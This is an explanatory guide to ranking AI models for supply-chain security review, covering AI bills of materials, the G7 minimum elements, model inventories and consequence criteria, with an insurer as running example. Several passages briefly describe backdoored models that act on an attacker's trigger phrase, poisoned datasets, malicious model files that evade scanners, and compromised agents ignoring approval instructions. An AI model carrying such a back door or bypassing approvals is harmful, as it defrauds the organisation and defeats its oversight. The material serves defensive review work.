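# Which AI models to document first: ranking AI components by risk for supply-chain security review

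## What does documenting an AI model involve, and why rank models at all?

An AI model is a file or set of files containing numbers called parameters or weights, which a developer produces by running a training program on a large body of data. Most organisations adapt a model that someone else has trained and build it into an application, so they depend on data, software and people outside their control. AI supply-chain security aims to stop attackers from exploiting that dependence and to limit the damage when they succeed. An attacker might, for instance, hide malicious code in a model file or plant false examples in a training dataset. AI risk in general is broader, because it includes harm from models that nobody has tampered with, such as a lending model that discriminates against some applicants. A lending model that treats applicants fairly may still contain a back door.

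Part of supply-chain security review is documenting what each AI model consists of and where its parts came from. An organisation with dozens or hundreds of models cannot document them all in detail at once, so it has to decide where to begin.

### How a model reaches an organisation

Suppose an insurer wants a program that drafts replies to claims letters. A software company has already trained a base model (a general-purpose model meant for others to build on) on text it collected from the web, and put the weights on a model hub, a public site for sharing models. A researcher then downloaded the base model, trained it further on insurance documents (a step called fine-tuning) and uploaded the result under a new name. The insurer's engineers download this second model and train an adapter, a small add-on file that adjusts the model's behaviour, on the insurer's own letters. They then connect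 the model and adapter to a database of policies. The claims department sees only a text box, but a fault or an attack could have come from the people who wrote the web pages, the software company, the researcher, the hub or the insurer's own engineers.

The insurer could also have rented a hosted model, which runs on a supplier's computers and which customers use over a network. Renting avoids most of the steps, but the insurer can no longer examine the files, and the supplier may change the model without telling anyone. *AI's Weakest Link*, an opinion article in Business Today, mentions operators who noticed such unannounced changes in behaviour but had no published list of changes and no way to return to the earlier version.

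Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*, collected 2,942,466 public model records from Hugging Face, a widely used hub. Of these, 97,940 had more than 100 downloads. A single entry on the hub can hold weights, configuration files, licence information, references to datasets and a model card, which is a page describing the model's purpose and limits. AI projects also use a lot of ordinary software. Business Today describes a representative set of about 50 open-source AI projects that pulls in around 12,000 software packages, including those that other packages depend on. Some dependencies are not listed at all. For example, an adapter works properly only with the exact version of the base model it was trained for, but no software manifest records the pairing.

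The term "AI component" covers all of these parts, from datasets and adapters to software libraries, hosted services and hardware.

### From the software bill of materials to the AI bill of materials

The pattern for documenting such parts comes from ordinary software. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a program's components, the components inside those, and so on. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partner agencies compare it to a list of ingredients. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) lists 17 data fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself, such as its author and the tool that produced it. The other eight describe each component, including its name, version, producer, licence and hash, a short string computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file.

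Such a list is useful when a component turns out to be faulty. Log4Shell, a flaw in a common logging library, became public in December 2021. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) puts the number of software projects that carried it as a hidden dependency at more than 10 million. A company with good SBOMs could search them for the library instead of having to search the software itself.

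An SBOM of the insurer's application would list its libraries and perhaps the model file, but it would have no place for the web pages and insurance documents that shaped the model. An AI bill of materials (AI BOM) also records datasets, base models, training environments and evaluation results. This matters for security because an attacker can plant misleading examples in a dataset without changing any software library. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) points out that analysing software dependencies alone does not detect weaknesses that enter through compromised data.

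An AI BOM also differs from a model card, though it often draws on one. Erfan and colleagues describe the card as an account of a model's behaviour and intended use, whereas the AI BOM puts supply-chain facts into fields that a program can search. The AI BOM doesn't replace the SBOM either. Because AI is software, CISA applies its 17 SBOM fields to AI systems and adds no AI-specific ones.

The two dominant file formats are SPDX, introduced in 2011 to describe software packages and their licences, and CycloneDX, introduced in 2018 to trace vulnerabilities through dependencies. Both can now describe models and datasets, though sources disagree on when this support was added. Zhang and colleagues date it to June 2023 for CycloneDX (version 1.5) and October 2024 for SPDX (version 3.0), while the technology news site VentureBeat gives April 2024 for both and names 1.6 as the CycloneDX version.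 The discrepancy matters little in practice, since current versions of either format will do.

### The G7 minimum elements

A format specifies how to record facts but not which facts to collect. In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, through the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, proposed what to collect. *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* sorts the information into seven clusters, in addition to the ordinary SBOM fields.

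| Cluster | What it describes | Sample elements | Number of elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | The AI BOM document itself | Author, timestamp, tool name | 10 |
| System-level properties | The AI system as a whole | Components, data flow, intended application area | 9 |
| Models | Each model in the system | Producer, hash value, training properties | 13 |
| Dataset properties | Data used during a model's life cycle | Provenance, sensitivity, licence | 10 |
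| Infrastructure | What the system runs on | Software dependencies, link to a hardware bill of materials | 2 |
| Security properties | Protective measures and known weaknesses | Security controls, vulnerability references | 4 |
| Key performance indicators | Measurements of the system and its models | Security metrics, operational performance | 2 |

The elements add up to 50, and a separate machine-readable version of the list, *G7 SBOM for AI* (2026), numbers them the same way. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, gives 48 fields without explaining the figure. It may leave out one of the two-element clusters, but this is a guess.

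Some elements of an AI BOM, such as the model's name, take a moment to enter, while others require research. Dataset provenance covers where the data came from, who created it, how it was collected, cleaned and labelled and, for synthetic data, how it was generated. The model description includes known limitations, software dependencies and lineage, which is the chain of earlier models from which this one descends. When the person compiling the AI BOM can't access the model file, as with most hosted models, the guidance is to mark the hash as unknown. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considers all the clusters apart from metadata equally important, which doesn't help an organisation decide what to fill in first. The group also discussed a separate element for a system's autonomy but decided against it.

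The document states that the elements "are not mandatory" and create no requirements, standards or legislation, although some jurisdictions may demand similar information under their own laws. Friedman and Leiserson object that a voluntary list can hardly serve as a baseline or a floor, which is what "minimum elements" meant when a US agency first defined them for SBOMs in 2021. They add that some entries, such as "security controls" and "model input-output properties", are too open-ended for different organisations to fill in consistently. They also think the drafting lacked the broad community participation that made the SBOM list workable. Friedman led much of that earlier work in the US government, so he is partly defending a process he helped to build.

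Others were more positive about the same guidance. In CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI 'ingredients list'*, Dmitry Raidman, whose company Cybeats sells SBOM tools, called it "a clear baseline" that covers 80 to 90% of what is needed. Daniel Bardenstein of Manifest Cyber also welcomed it but questioned how easily organisations could implement it.

The objection that the fields are voluntary seems weaker than the objection that some of them are vague. CISA also says that its SBOM elements create no new requirements, yet it presents them as the baseline an SBOM should meet. A customer can check whether an AI BOM contains a hash and whether the hash matches the file, but nobody can say when a list of "security controls" is complete. Two suppliers may therefore both claim to have filled in that field after doing very different amounts of work.

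### Why an order is needed

The effort grows quickly with the number of models. An organisation with 200 models, each with two datasets of its own, would need 200 × (13 + 2 × 10) = 6,600 entries for the model and dataset clusters alone, before describing the systems around the models. The entries also need updating. CISA asks for a new SBOM with every software version, and AI models change through retraining and new adapters as well as conventional updates.

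Automation helps less with documenting AI models than with documenting software. Established tools produce a complete software inventory in minutes, according to VentureBeat, while those for AI are at an earlier stage and organisations may have to fill the gaps by hand. One reason is that existing generators commonly take their information from the model card, according to *ES-Trace* (2026), a paper on what the makers of code-generating models disclose. They therefore miss anything the publisher left out of the card. Erfan and colleagues found that the AI-specific fields were poorly filled across the AI BOMs they generated. Someone then has to look for the missing information in papers, ask suppliers for it or record it as unknown.

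Documenting models is useful mainly after an attack. In early 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs found malicious models that used a technique called nullifAI to evade a common scanner. VentureBeat argues that documented provenance would have immediately shown which organisations had downloaded them, but would have been practically useless for preventing the downloads. It describes AI BOMs as "forensics, not firewalls." They do not stop an attacker from poisoning a model during training or block prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads.

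Advocates of AI BOMs largely concede this. Friedman and Leiserson write that the records alone do little to improve a customer's supply-chain security, but make it possible to respond quickly to new information. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, likewise names shorter response times as the benefit in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). Even that benefit depends on more than the records. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considers an SBOM for AI insufficient by itself and wants organisations to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

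If the main benefit of a detailed record is a faster response, its value depends on how likely its owner is to need it and how much harm a slow response would do. An AI BOM for a model that drafts lunch menus may never be worth the afternoon spent on it, but for a model that reads medical files in six hospitals, saving a few days in an emergency could justify a great deal of tedious work beforehand. This is why ranking helps. If every model takes equal effort to document, working in alphabetical order would take as much effort as working in order of risk, but would leave the organisation exposed to the most serious risks for longer.

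Advice on which models to document first tends to be brief. VentureBeat recommends trying AI BOMs on "the top 20% of risk models first," meaning those "touching customer data or making business decisions." For each model, it suggests documenting the architecture, training data sources, base model lineage and software frameworks.

The article cites no survey, incident record or calculation to support 20% over 10% or 40%, so the figure is best read as advice to start small. The two criteria are more useful, but they consider only the damage a model could do, not the likelihood that somebody has tampered with it. In a bank or a hospital, nearly every model in use may meet them, in which case they would not rank the models at all. "Making business decisions" would also work equally well as a test for finding unfair or inaccurate models, which are not necessarily the ones an attacker can reach.

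### Listing, documenting and testing

Much confusion about priorities comes from treating three decisions as one: which models to list, which to document in detail and which to test.

Listing a model means entering it in an inventory with a few facts about it. VentureBeat considers a spreadsheet sufficient, with columns for the model's name, owner, data classification, deployment location, source and date of last verification. All models need to be listed before ranking begins, because an organisation can't rank a model that is missing from the list. A complete list also helps when a model is found to be compromised, because the response team can use even a one-line entry to check whether the organisation uses the model and whom to call.

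The 20% advice applies to detailed documentation, meaning the AI BOM. An AI BOM records what suppliers and developers have declared about a model. Those declarations can be wrong, so a model with a complete AI BOM could still have a back door. *ES-Trace* notes that model cards, datasheets and SBOMs rarely provide verifiable evidence of a model's security.

To test the component itself, engineers can compare a file's hash with the published one, scan the file for code that runs when a program loads it, or probe the model for suspicious behaviour. But a matching hash proves only that the file is the one its publisher released, and Business Today points out that nobody can learn what a model will do by inspecting its weights.

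The best order for documenting models can differ from the best order for testing them. Suppose the insurer uses a hosted model from a large supplier for all its correspondence with customers, and a trainee has downloaded a small model from an unknown account for an experiment. The hosted model needs the fuller record because a compromise would reach every customer, but the insurer cannot scan it without having its files. The trainee's model hardly needs an AI BOM, but it does need a scan before anyone loads it, because some model files can run code on the machine that opens them, and the trainee's computer may be on the same network as the claims database.

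## What must be known about every model before any can be ranked?

The insurer could single out the trainee's model for a scan because somebody knew that it existed and where it came from. Ranking requires facts like these about every model, but it is meant to limit the work of gathering them. If the insurer traced the training data of all its models to find the risky ones, it would have done much of the documentation before it knew which models to document first.

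The usual solution is to gather facts in two rounds. Every model first gets a short record of facts that somebody in the organisation can supply in a few minutes. Only the models that rank highly on those facts then get an AI BOM. The first ranking will contain mistakes, which the organisation can correct as it learns more.

The US government collects information about its own AI in a similar way. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the White House budget office's instructions to federal agencies, lists 23 fields that may apply to any use of AI, such as its purpose, stage of development and vendor. Agencies answer nine more questions about deployed uses that they class as high-impact, such as whether anyone tested the system beforehand and whether people can appeal its decisions. An agency can report each of 20 common uses, such as transcribing meetings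 or sorting email, just once, however many offices have it.

The arrangement is worth copying, but the questions don't suit a supply-chain security review. Most of the extra ones concern harm to the people a system affects, and none of the 23 basic fields records which model the system runs on. The list of common uses also includes writing code and managing security controls, where a compromised model could do serious damage. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that New Zealand's NCSC issued with cyber agencies from seven other countries, advises organisations to prioritise components and vendors responsible for critical security functions.

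### A short record for every model

The six columns of VentureBeat's spreadsheet are enough to locate a model in an emergency, but they provide little basis for ranking it. The data classification and place of deployment give a rough idea of the possible damage, and the source gives some indication of how likely a compromise is. If the last check was two years ago, the other columns may be out of date.

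A name alone may not identify a model. Friedman and Leiserson warn that different models can share a name and that organisations abbreviate names inconsistently, so the record also needs a version and, where one exists, a hub identifier. They also distinguish a model's supplier, who provided it to the organisation, from its origin, who created or trained it. For a model from a public hub, these are usually different parties.

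The six columns also leave out what the model can do. Two models may read the same confidential claims, but if one suggests wording to a clerk and the other can issue payments, a compromise of the second is much worse. In December 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of its *Cybersecurity AI Profile*. According to The National Law Review, the draft urges organisations to list their models, agents (AI programs that can take actions), datasets and access keys, as well as AI embedded in other products and its permissions, and to map how data flows between them.

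Ranking also depends on which systems would be affected if the model failed or an attacker altered it. These are easiest to identify if each model has a single row listing all the systems that use it. An inventory with one row per use, like the federal one, can spread a shared model over a dozen rows that all look unimportant. It also helps to record the model's immediate parent, if known, because several models may descend from the same one.

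With these additions, the insurer's records for two of its models might look like this.

| Field | Model for customer letters | Trainee's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Supplier's product name and release number | Name on the hub and identifier of the exact revision |
| Owner | Head of customer correspondence | Trainee's manager |
| Data classification | Confidential | Public test data |
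| Place of deployment | Supplier's servers | Office computer, possibly on the claims network |
| Source (supplier and origin) | One large company for both | Public hub; unknown account |
| Last checked | Last month | Never |
| What it can do | Read policies and draft letters | Answer the trainee's questions |
| What depends on it | All correspondence with customers | Nothing |
| Parent model | Supplier does not say | Unknown |

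Nine fields for 200 models come to 1,800 entries. If the insurer then completes all 33 model and dataset entries for each of the top 40 models, it adds 1,320, for a total of 3,120 instead of the 6,600 needed to document everything. Each extra field in the short record requires another 200 answers, so a field is worth adding only if its answers could change the order. Licence terms matter to the legal department but would rarely move a model up a security ranking. Training data sources might change a model's rank, but finding them takes research that the short record is meant to postpone.

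### Finding the models

No single source will give the insurer a complete list. It can start with existing records, then question people once it has something specific to ask.

Cloud bills are the easiest place to begin. VentureBeat suggests looking for charges from Amazon's SageMaker and Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, which are platforms for building and running AI. A charge proves that somebody is paying for AI and usually shows which team to ask. But the charge for an ordinary rented server looks the same whether or not the server runs a model, and a free chatbot account doesn't appear on the bill. In Harness' *The AI Security Blind Spot*, a survey of 500 security practitioners, 47% said their teams check with the finance department to track AI spending.

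Network logs show downloads from hubs such as Hugging Face and calls to hosted models. They can also show a model that an application fetches only when it starts, which someone reading the source code might miss. But logs go back only so far, and they omit files that colleagues passed to each other and most activity on home networks. If the insurer follows VentureBeat's advice to keep internal copies of models, the log may show one download of a model that twenty teams use.

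Engineers can then search the organisation's code for model names and for libraries that load models. They can also run a secret scan to find API keys, the passwords that programs use to identify themselves to a hosted service. Someone with a key could call the service, but finding one doesn't show that anyone does. VentureBeat recommends checking environment variables, the settings a program reads when it starts, and warns that accounting and finance teams may have built AI applications that connect directly to company data. A code search may also find the base model but miss an adapter, since teams can change adapters without version control.

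Purchasing records help identify AI inside bought software, but a contract typically names the product, not the model in it, and the supplier may have added AI years after the sale. Some buyers don't count such products as AI. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, from its purchasing rules. But OMB's inventory guidance covers embedded AI, so a federal agency that relied on its list of AI purchases would have an incomplete inventory. Buyers can fill these gaps by asking their existing software suppliers which AI features they have added and whether those features are switched on.

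That leaves the AI that staff use without approval, often called shadow AI. Logs can show that somebody visited a chatbot's website, but only that person can explain what they used it for and what data they entered. Staff surveys can therefore uncover facts that no technical method will, provided people recognise that what they use is AI and are willing to admit to it. If admitting to a tool only gets it taken away, fewer people will answer the next survey honestly. VentureBeat advises redirecting people to secure alternatives.

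How the organisation words and follows up a survey greatly affects what it finds. A 2023 California law requires state agencies to report automated systems that assist or replace human decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. In the first year they reported none, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), although the corrections department had used COMPAS, a program for assessing prisoners, for at least a decade. For the next report, *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), the California Department of Technology surveyed 182 agencies and followed up with interviews. The inventory now lists six systems in use, including bought products such as Turnitin's detector of AI-written text and a Thomson Reuters tool for finding unemployment fraud.

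The department credits its closer questioning for the increase. But by its own account, it interviewed agencies that had reported a high-risk system, which helps more with removing wrong entries than with finding missing ones. Six agencies withdrew theirs. CalMatters notes that the inventory still omits Poppy, the state's AI assistant, and the California State University's contract for ChatGPT. The law concerns consequential decisions, so neither omission is necessarily an error, but both would belong in an inventory for supply-chain security.

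California asked agencies to identify their systems and judge their risk in the same answer, so an owner who underestimated a system's risk left it off the list. It seems better to ask staff which software they use to sort, score, search or draft anything, and to have someone else rank the risk. OMB also tells agencies to include a use when they are unsure.

A legal duty to keep an inventory does not guarantee a complete or accurate one. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the inventories of 20 agencies and found that only five gave comprehensive information about every use. Two agencies had listed things they later decided were not AI. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, as MeriTalk reported in *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Its first, with seven entries, appeared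 in March 2026.

Comparing two methods gives a rough estimate of how many models both have missed. Suppose network logs show 40 models and a staff survey finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The survey found half of the models in the logs. If it found half of all models, there are 60, of which the insurer has found 50. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. The estimate is probably too low for AI, because a model someone hides from the survey may well be missing from the logs too.

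Even a complete list soon goes out of date. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) shows that 11 agencies reported 571 AI uses in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Some of the increase may come from better reporting, but an inventory updated once a year could still miss a large share of the AI in use. Adding each model when somebody approves or buys it is less work than finding it later.

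### How many organisations know where their models run?

The best-known figure comes from a Harness survey in which 62% of respondents said they had no way to tell where their organisation uses large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots. Sapio Research surveyed 200 people in the US and 100 each in the UK, Germany and France, and Harness released the results in November 2025. Harness sells software-development and security tools, so it benefits from alarming results. Some of the survey's statements also invited agreement, such as one that called shadow AI "a gaping chasm" in the respondent's security.

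Harness' own figures cast doubt on VentureBeat's explanation for the 62%, that "nobody asked," since 57% of teams run inventory checks with developers and 59% monitor the traffic between programs to find LLMs. If these percentages cover the same 500 people, at least 21% both monitor traffic and say they have no way to tell. Perhaps they meant only that their methods don't give a full picture.

Other surveys give very different numbers, partly because they ask different questions. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), commissioned by the software company AvePoint, reports that 17.6% of organisations cannot determine whether employees use unsanctioned AI tools, up from 6.3% a year earlier. For agents, the share is 21.1%. A company may know that its staff use unapproved chatbots without knowing where. The consultancy Protiviti polled 345 executives, board members and IT leaders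 in February 2026. Nearly half of the large organisations lacked full visibility into employee AI use, according to BriefGlance's *47% of Large Enterprises Lack Visibility Into Employee AI Use*.

Managers may also overestimate what they know. In CultureAI's *The State of Enterprise AI Usage*, a survey of 300 senior leaders in regulated industries, 72% believed they had full visibility and 65% had uncovered unauthorised AI, so at least 37% reported both. CultureAI calls this an illusion of control, though an organisation with good monitoring would also uncover unauthorised AI.

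ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security staff, ran a large poll independently of any software vendor. Its *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) found that 90% of respondents believe employees in their organisation use AI. Only 18% said their organisation requires staff to disclose AI-assisted work and enforces the rule, while 32% said it had no such requirement. This is indirect evidence about where models run, but it means many organisations can't count on staff to volunteer that information.

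The surveys are too different to yield a reliable percentage. An organisation compiling its first inventory should still expect it to be incomplete.

### Ranking a model when facts are missing

Even a short record will have blanks. Friedman and Leiserson want organisations to record "known unknowns", including models that unknown people have modified. An empty cell could mean that nobody has looked, that the supplier refused to answer or that the question doesn't apply, so it helps to record the reason. Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft, in an article for the industry group SAFECode, suggests that analysts review automatically generated AI BOMs and fill in unknown values in the critical fields until the record is good enough for its purpose. The same review would work for the short record.

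When a fact about a model is missing, the model still needs a place in the order while people look for the answer. One workable rule is to give it the highest provisional risk tier that any plausible answer would justify. A risk tier is a class, such as high, medium or low, that decides how much documentation and review a model gets. Suppose nobody remembers whether an old model for sorting claims only labels them or can also approve payments. If labelling would put it in the low tier and approving payments in the high tier, it goes in the high tier until somebody checks. If it belongs in the high tier for other reasons, the question can wait.

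Treating blanks as low risk would reward owners for leaving fields empty, though it would be simpler. Treating them all as high risk could make the ranking much less useful. If 120 of the insurer's 200 models lack a data classification and all of them land in the high tier, the ranking will barely distinguish between models. Most such blanks are easy to fill, because the organisation decides what data a model receives, where it runs and what it may do. The insurer should phone the model owners to fill these blanks before it assigns any provisional tiers.

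Facts about origin and lineage are harder to get because outsiders hold them. Friedman and Leiserson point out that many of the largest commercial suppliers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so these gaps are common among the most widely used models. A deadline will not make these suppliers disclose them, but the insurer can record the refusal, rank the model on what it does know, and raise the matter at contract renewal.

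If somebody can fill a gap, the provisional tier should come with a person responsible for the gap, a deadline, and a consequence for missing it. Otherwise the tier will become permanent. The insurer might give the owner of the claims-sorting model two weeks to find out whether the model can approve payments. If the owner doesn't answer by then, the engineers cut the model off from the payment system so that it can't approve them.

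## Which models would do the most damage if compromised?

It helps to judge consequence, the damage a compromise would do, separately from likelihood, the chance that one has happened or will happen. For example, cutting the claims-sorting model off from the payment system limits the harm it could do, but doesn't change the chance that somebody has already tampered with it. To judge consequence, the insurer assumes, however unlikely it is, that an attacker already controls the model, and works out what the attacker could do with it.

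An attacker can do more harm with a model than the model's ordinary mistakes would. If an insurer's model wrongly approves 1 in 200 claims at random, most of those claims are probably of ordinary size, and the insurer can budget for the loss. An attacker who has planted a back door in the model can choose which claims it approves, and would choose expensive ones. The model may therefore rank as a high risk in a supply-chain security review even if it ranked as a low risk in an accuracy review.

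### Working down from the organisation's goals

*Criticality Analysis Process Model* (Paulsen, Boyens and colleagues, 2018; NIST IR 8179) describes a method for ranking systems and components of any kind by their importance to an organisation's goals and the harm that would follow if they failed or worked badly. The idea comes from safety engineering, which involves listing the ways each part of a machine could fail and how serious each failure would be.

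The method has five processes, labelled A to E. In process A, the insurer writes down who will do the rating, on what scale, and which events require a new rating, such as a change to the system or a newly discovered vulnerability. In process B, it lists the activities that serve each of its goals and rates them. For the goal of paying valid claims promptly and rejecting false ones, the activities run from receiving a claim to writing to the customer, and the insurer might rate approval and payment high and letters moderate. In process C, it identifies the systems that carry out the high-rated activities, and in process D, the components inside those systems, including the claims-sorting model. In process E, it works back from components to goals to look for connections it missed, and might find that the claims-sorting model and the model for customer letters share a base model.

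Working downwards saves effort because nobody has to analyse the parts of an unimportant system. But it misses any model with no official role in the insurer's work, such as the trainee's experiment, so it can't replace the inventory.

Processes B, C and D each include a step that suits AI particularly well. The analyst describes what would happen in several "operating states", four of them abnormal. For a model that approves small claims, the states might look like this.

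| Operating state | What happens |
|---|---|
| Not operating | Clerks approve the claims by hand and customers wait longer |
| Impaired | The model works slowly, or exposes claimants' details while it works |
| Increased operation | The model approves far more claims than usual before anyone can check them |
| Unintended operation | The model handles ordinary claims correctly but also approves any claim containing a phrase the attacker chose |

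In the first row's scenario, clerks can take over the model's work within the hour. If the model had a back door, as in the last row, they would not take over, because nothing would appear to be wrong. Emergency planning often considers only the first row, which makes the model look unimportant.

If a supplier reveals too little about a component, Paulsen and colleagues suggest alternatives such as testing it extensively, obtaining assurances in the contract, or assuming it is critical and protecting it accordingly. Missing information is less of a problem for hosted models, because the damage from a compromise depends mostly on what the insurer sends to the model and allows it to do.

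Two pieces of their advice need care. They expect fairly few components to rate high, and suspect an error if many do. But a hospital might have many, and would then need a finer scale. They also adjust the final ratings for safeguards and known threats. An organisation that scores likelihood separately should leave out these adjustments, or it will count the same threat twice.

Paulsen and colleagues derived the method by comparing existing ones and consulting a small number of experts, and they illustrate it with two worked examples. This work makes the method a sensible way to organise the analysis, but does not show that organisations using it choose better priorities.

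### Six criteria for consequence

IR 8179 leaves each organisation to decide how to measure importance. Six criteria cover most of what an attacker could gain from compromising an AI model.

| Criterion | High case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of data | Searches medical reports from injury claims | Answers questions about a public brochure |
| Weight in decisions | Decides which claims anyone checks for fraud | Suggests subject lines for a clerk's emails |
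| Authority to act | Issues payments without approval | Has no tools and can only reply in a chat window |
| Importance of the function | Detects intruders on the insurer's network | Drafts canteen menus |
| Dependent systems | Base model behind letters, claims and fraud checks | Model in one team's prototype |
| Detection and reversal | Could leak medical files, which nobody can recall | Sorts post, and clerks re-sort a stray letter the same day |

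**Sensitivity of data.** An attacker inside a hosted model's servers could copy everything the insurer sends there. Malicious code in a downloaded model file could copy any file the computer can open. Training data is also at risk, according to joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and other agencies (2025, updated March 2026). Attackers can extract passages of training data from a model, or work out whether a particular record was in it, even if the model no longer has access to the original data. The adapter the insurer trained on customer letters is therefore sensitive even if it only answers general questions.

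A simple measure of potential damage is the highest classification of data the model can access and the number of people whose records that includes. The data it normally reads is a poor guide, because an attacker could use the model to read anything else it can access. The same guidance notes that AI systems often gather large amounts of data in one place, and advises organisations to consider what else someone could derive from it. For example, treatment dates and postcodes may be harmless separately but identify a patient when combined.

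A compromised model can do damage by steering decisions, even if it takes no action itself. If an insurer's staff investigate only the claims that a fraud model flags, an attacker only has to keep the model from flagging theirs. The insurer can measure the model's influence by counting the decisions that follow its output without anyone checking the underlying evidence, and adding up the money involved. If staff rarely overrule the model, it could be because the model is usually right or because they accept whatever it suggests. The insurer can find out which by putting a few deliberately wrong outputs in the queue and seeing whether staff catch them.

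**Authority to act.** Some models can act directly, so an attacker who compromises one doesn't need staff to follow its advice. An agent acts by calling programs, known as tools, to do things such as send an email or change a record, using credentials that those programs accept. An attacker who controls the agent can do anything the credentials permit, including things the agent's designers never planned. In announcing separate joint guidance on agents, CISA (2026) lists privilege escalation, in which a program or person gains more access than intended, among the risks that come with agents' autonomy and connections. TechInformed reports that some agents can also create other agents to carry out parts of a task without continuous human involvement.

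To measure authority, the insurer can list each tool the model can use and note whether it can read, change or delete data, send data outside the company, or make payments. The list should also show what each tool's credentials give access to and whether a person must approve each action. Approval should lower the rating only if another system enforces it, because a compromised agent can ignore an instruction to ask first. For example, a payment system that rejects any payment without a manager's signature would stop the agent from paying anyone on its own.

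**Importance of the function.** In the worked example in IR 8179, analysts ask staff how long a process could be delayed before the organisation noticed, and what they would need in order to do the bare minimum. The answers give a rough measure of importance, in hours or days, that works well for functions whose failure is obvious but poorly for security. If a model that detects intruders stops raising alarms, the network seems quiet, and an attacker can move on to other systems unnoticed.

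That is a good reason for the joint guidance to prioritise the components and vendors behind critical security functions, which is the only explicit priority it sets. The Australian Cyber Security Centre doesn't say which functions are critical, and it leaves organisations to choose among its protective measures based on their own risk assessments. An insurer that applied only this rule would put its spam filter ahead of an agent that pays claims. The rule identifies some models that belong near the top but doesn't rank the rest.

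The longer a compromise lasts, the more damage it usually does. Suppose an insurer's AI agent pays out $200,000 a day and an attacker diverts 1% of it, or $2,000. The total loss is roughly $2,000 multiplied by the number of days the insurer needs to notice the attack and stop it. If the insurer checks its accounts monthly and needs two days to replace the agent, it loses $2,000 × (30 + 2) = $64,000. With daily checks, it loses $2,000 × (1 + 2) = $6,000. This calculation doesn't work for leaked medical files, because nearly all the harm may occur in the first minute.

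The insurer can estimate the time to notice by asking which routine check would reveal the problem and how often someone runs it. Accuracy tests may not reveal it, because a model with a back door can perform normally until the trigger appears in its input. According to the Australian guidance, comparing results with a reference dataset is useless if someone has poisoned that dataset too. The time to recover is easier to establish. Engineers can switch the model off for an afternoon and see how long it takes to restore an earlier version or return to manual work. A hosted model may have no earlier version to restore.

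### Shared components

Which systems use a component matters more than how many do. Suppose the insurer uses one base model in three places.

| System | Importance of the system | What the base model does there | Damage through the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims payment | High | Selects claims for immediate payment | High |
| Customer letters | Moderate | Suggests phrases that a clerk checks | Low |
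| Canteen menus | Low | Drafts menus | Low |

The base model takes the highest rating in the last column, which is high. Averaging would lower its rating every time another team used the model for something trivial, even though the possible damage to claims payment had not changed. The same rule applies to a dataset used to train several models, or to a software library that loads them.

Paulsen and colleagues generally rate a component no higher than the most critical system it supports. The rating can be lower if the component has little influence on that system, as with the phrase-suggesting model, which belongs to a moderately important system.

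This ceiling can be too low in two situations. The first is when many systems fail together. Suppose twelve teams each run a moderately important system on the same hosted model. Staff can do the work of one failed system by hand, but there may not be enough staff if all twelve fail. Paulsen and colleagues tell analysts to look for components that several critical functions share and for components from a single supplier, but the ceiling would still keep this model's rating at moderate. The insurer can correct the rating by treating the loss of all twelve systems at once as a separate event and rating that too.

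The second situation is when a component can reach systems it does not support. The trainee's model supports nothing important, so the ceiling would keep its rating at low. Yet malicious code in its file could reach the claims database if both are on the same network. When a downloaded file can run code, the insurer should rate the damage to everything the computer loading it can reach. Moving the experiment to an isolated computer would lower the rating immediately. The Australian guidance also recommends file formats that cannot run code, which would close this route but would not remove a back door in the model's behaviour.

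### AgentRiskBOM

Authority to act is the hardest of the six criteria to describe in a single column of an inventory. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, propose a machine-readable record for it. Their format has ten groups of fields:

- the agent's identity, owner and importance to the business
- the model and its supplier
- prompts and the controls on changing them
- tools, with their permissions and side effects
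- memory and data sources
- the surrounding software, including limits on running code and using the network
- autonomy, approval rules and an emergency stop
- communication with other agents
- logs
- the origin of the record itself

The record points to an existing SBOM or AI BOM for software packages and model lineage instead of repeating it. People can mark fields as unknown or not applicable, and they do not have to disclose the text of confidential prompts.

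The format includes a score from 0 to 100, calculated from six inputs: autonomy, the riskiest tool, data sensitivity, external exposure, memory persistence and weakness of governance. The governance input rises if, for example, logs are missing or credentials are too broad. The score therefore mixes the damage an agent could do with the quality of its safeguards. A separate rule marks an agent for priority review if its autonomy is at least A3 and its riskiest tool is at least T4. The paper doesn't define the levels on either scale, so another organisation would have to write its own definitions before using the rule.

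Dutta and Moharir tested AgentRiskBOM by using it to describe 13 open-source agents, including coding agents, agents that answer questions from retrieved documents, and systems of several agents. All 13 records passed an automatic check against the format. The researchers also drew up 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories and examined which kinds of record contained the fields a reviewer would need to notice each risk. AgentRiskBOM covered 100% of the applicable risk categories, compared with 20.9% for an AI BOM and 10.5% for an SBOM. In a comparison of 16 capabilities, AgentRiskBOM scored 14, while SBOMs scored 1 and two kinds of AI BOM scored 1.5 and 2.

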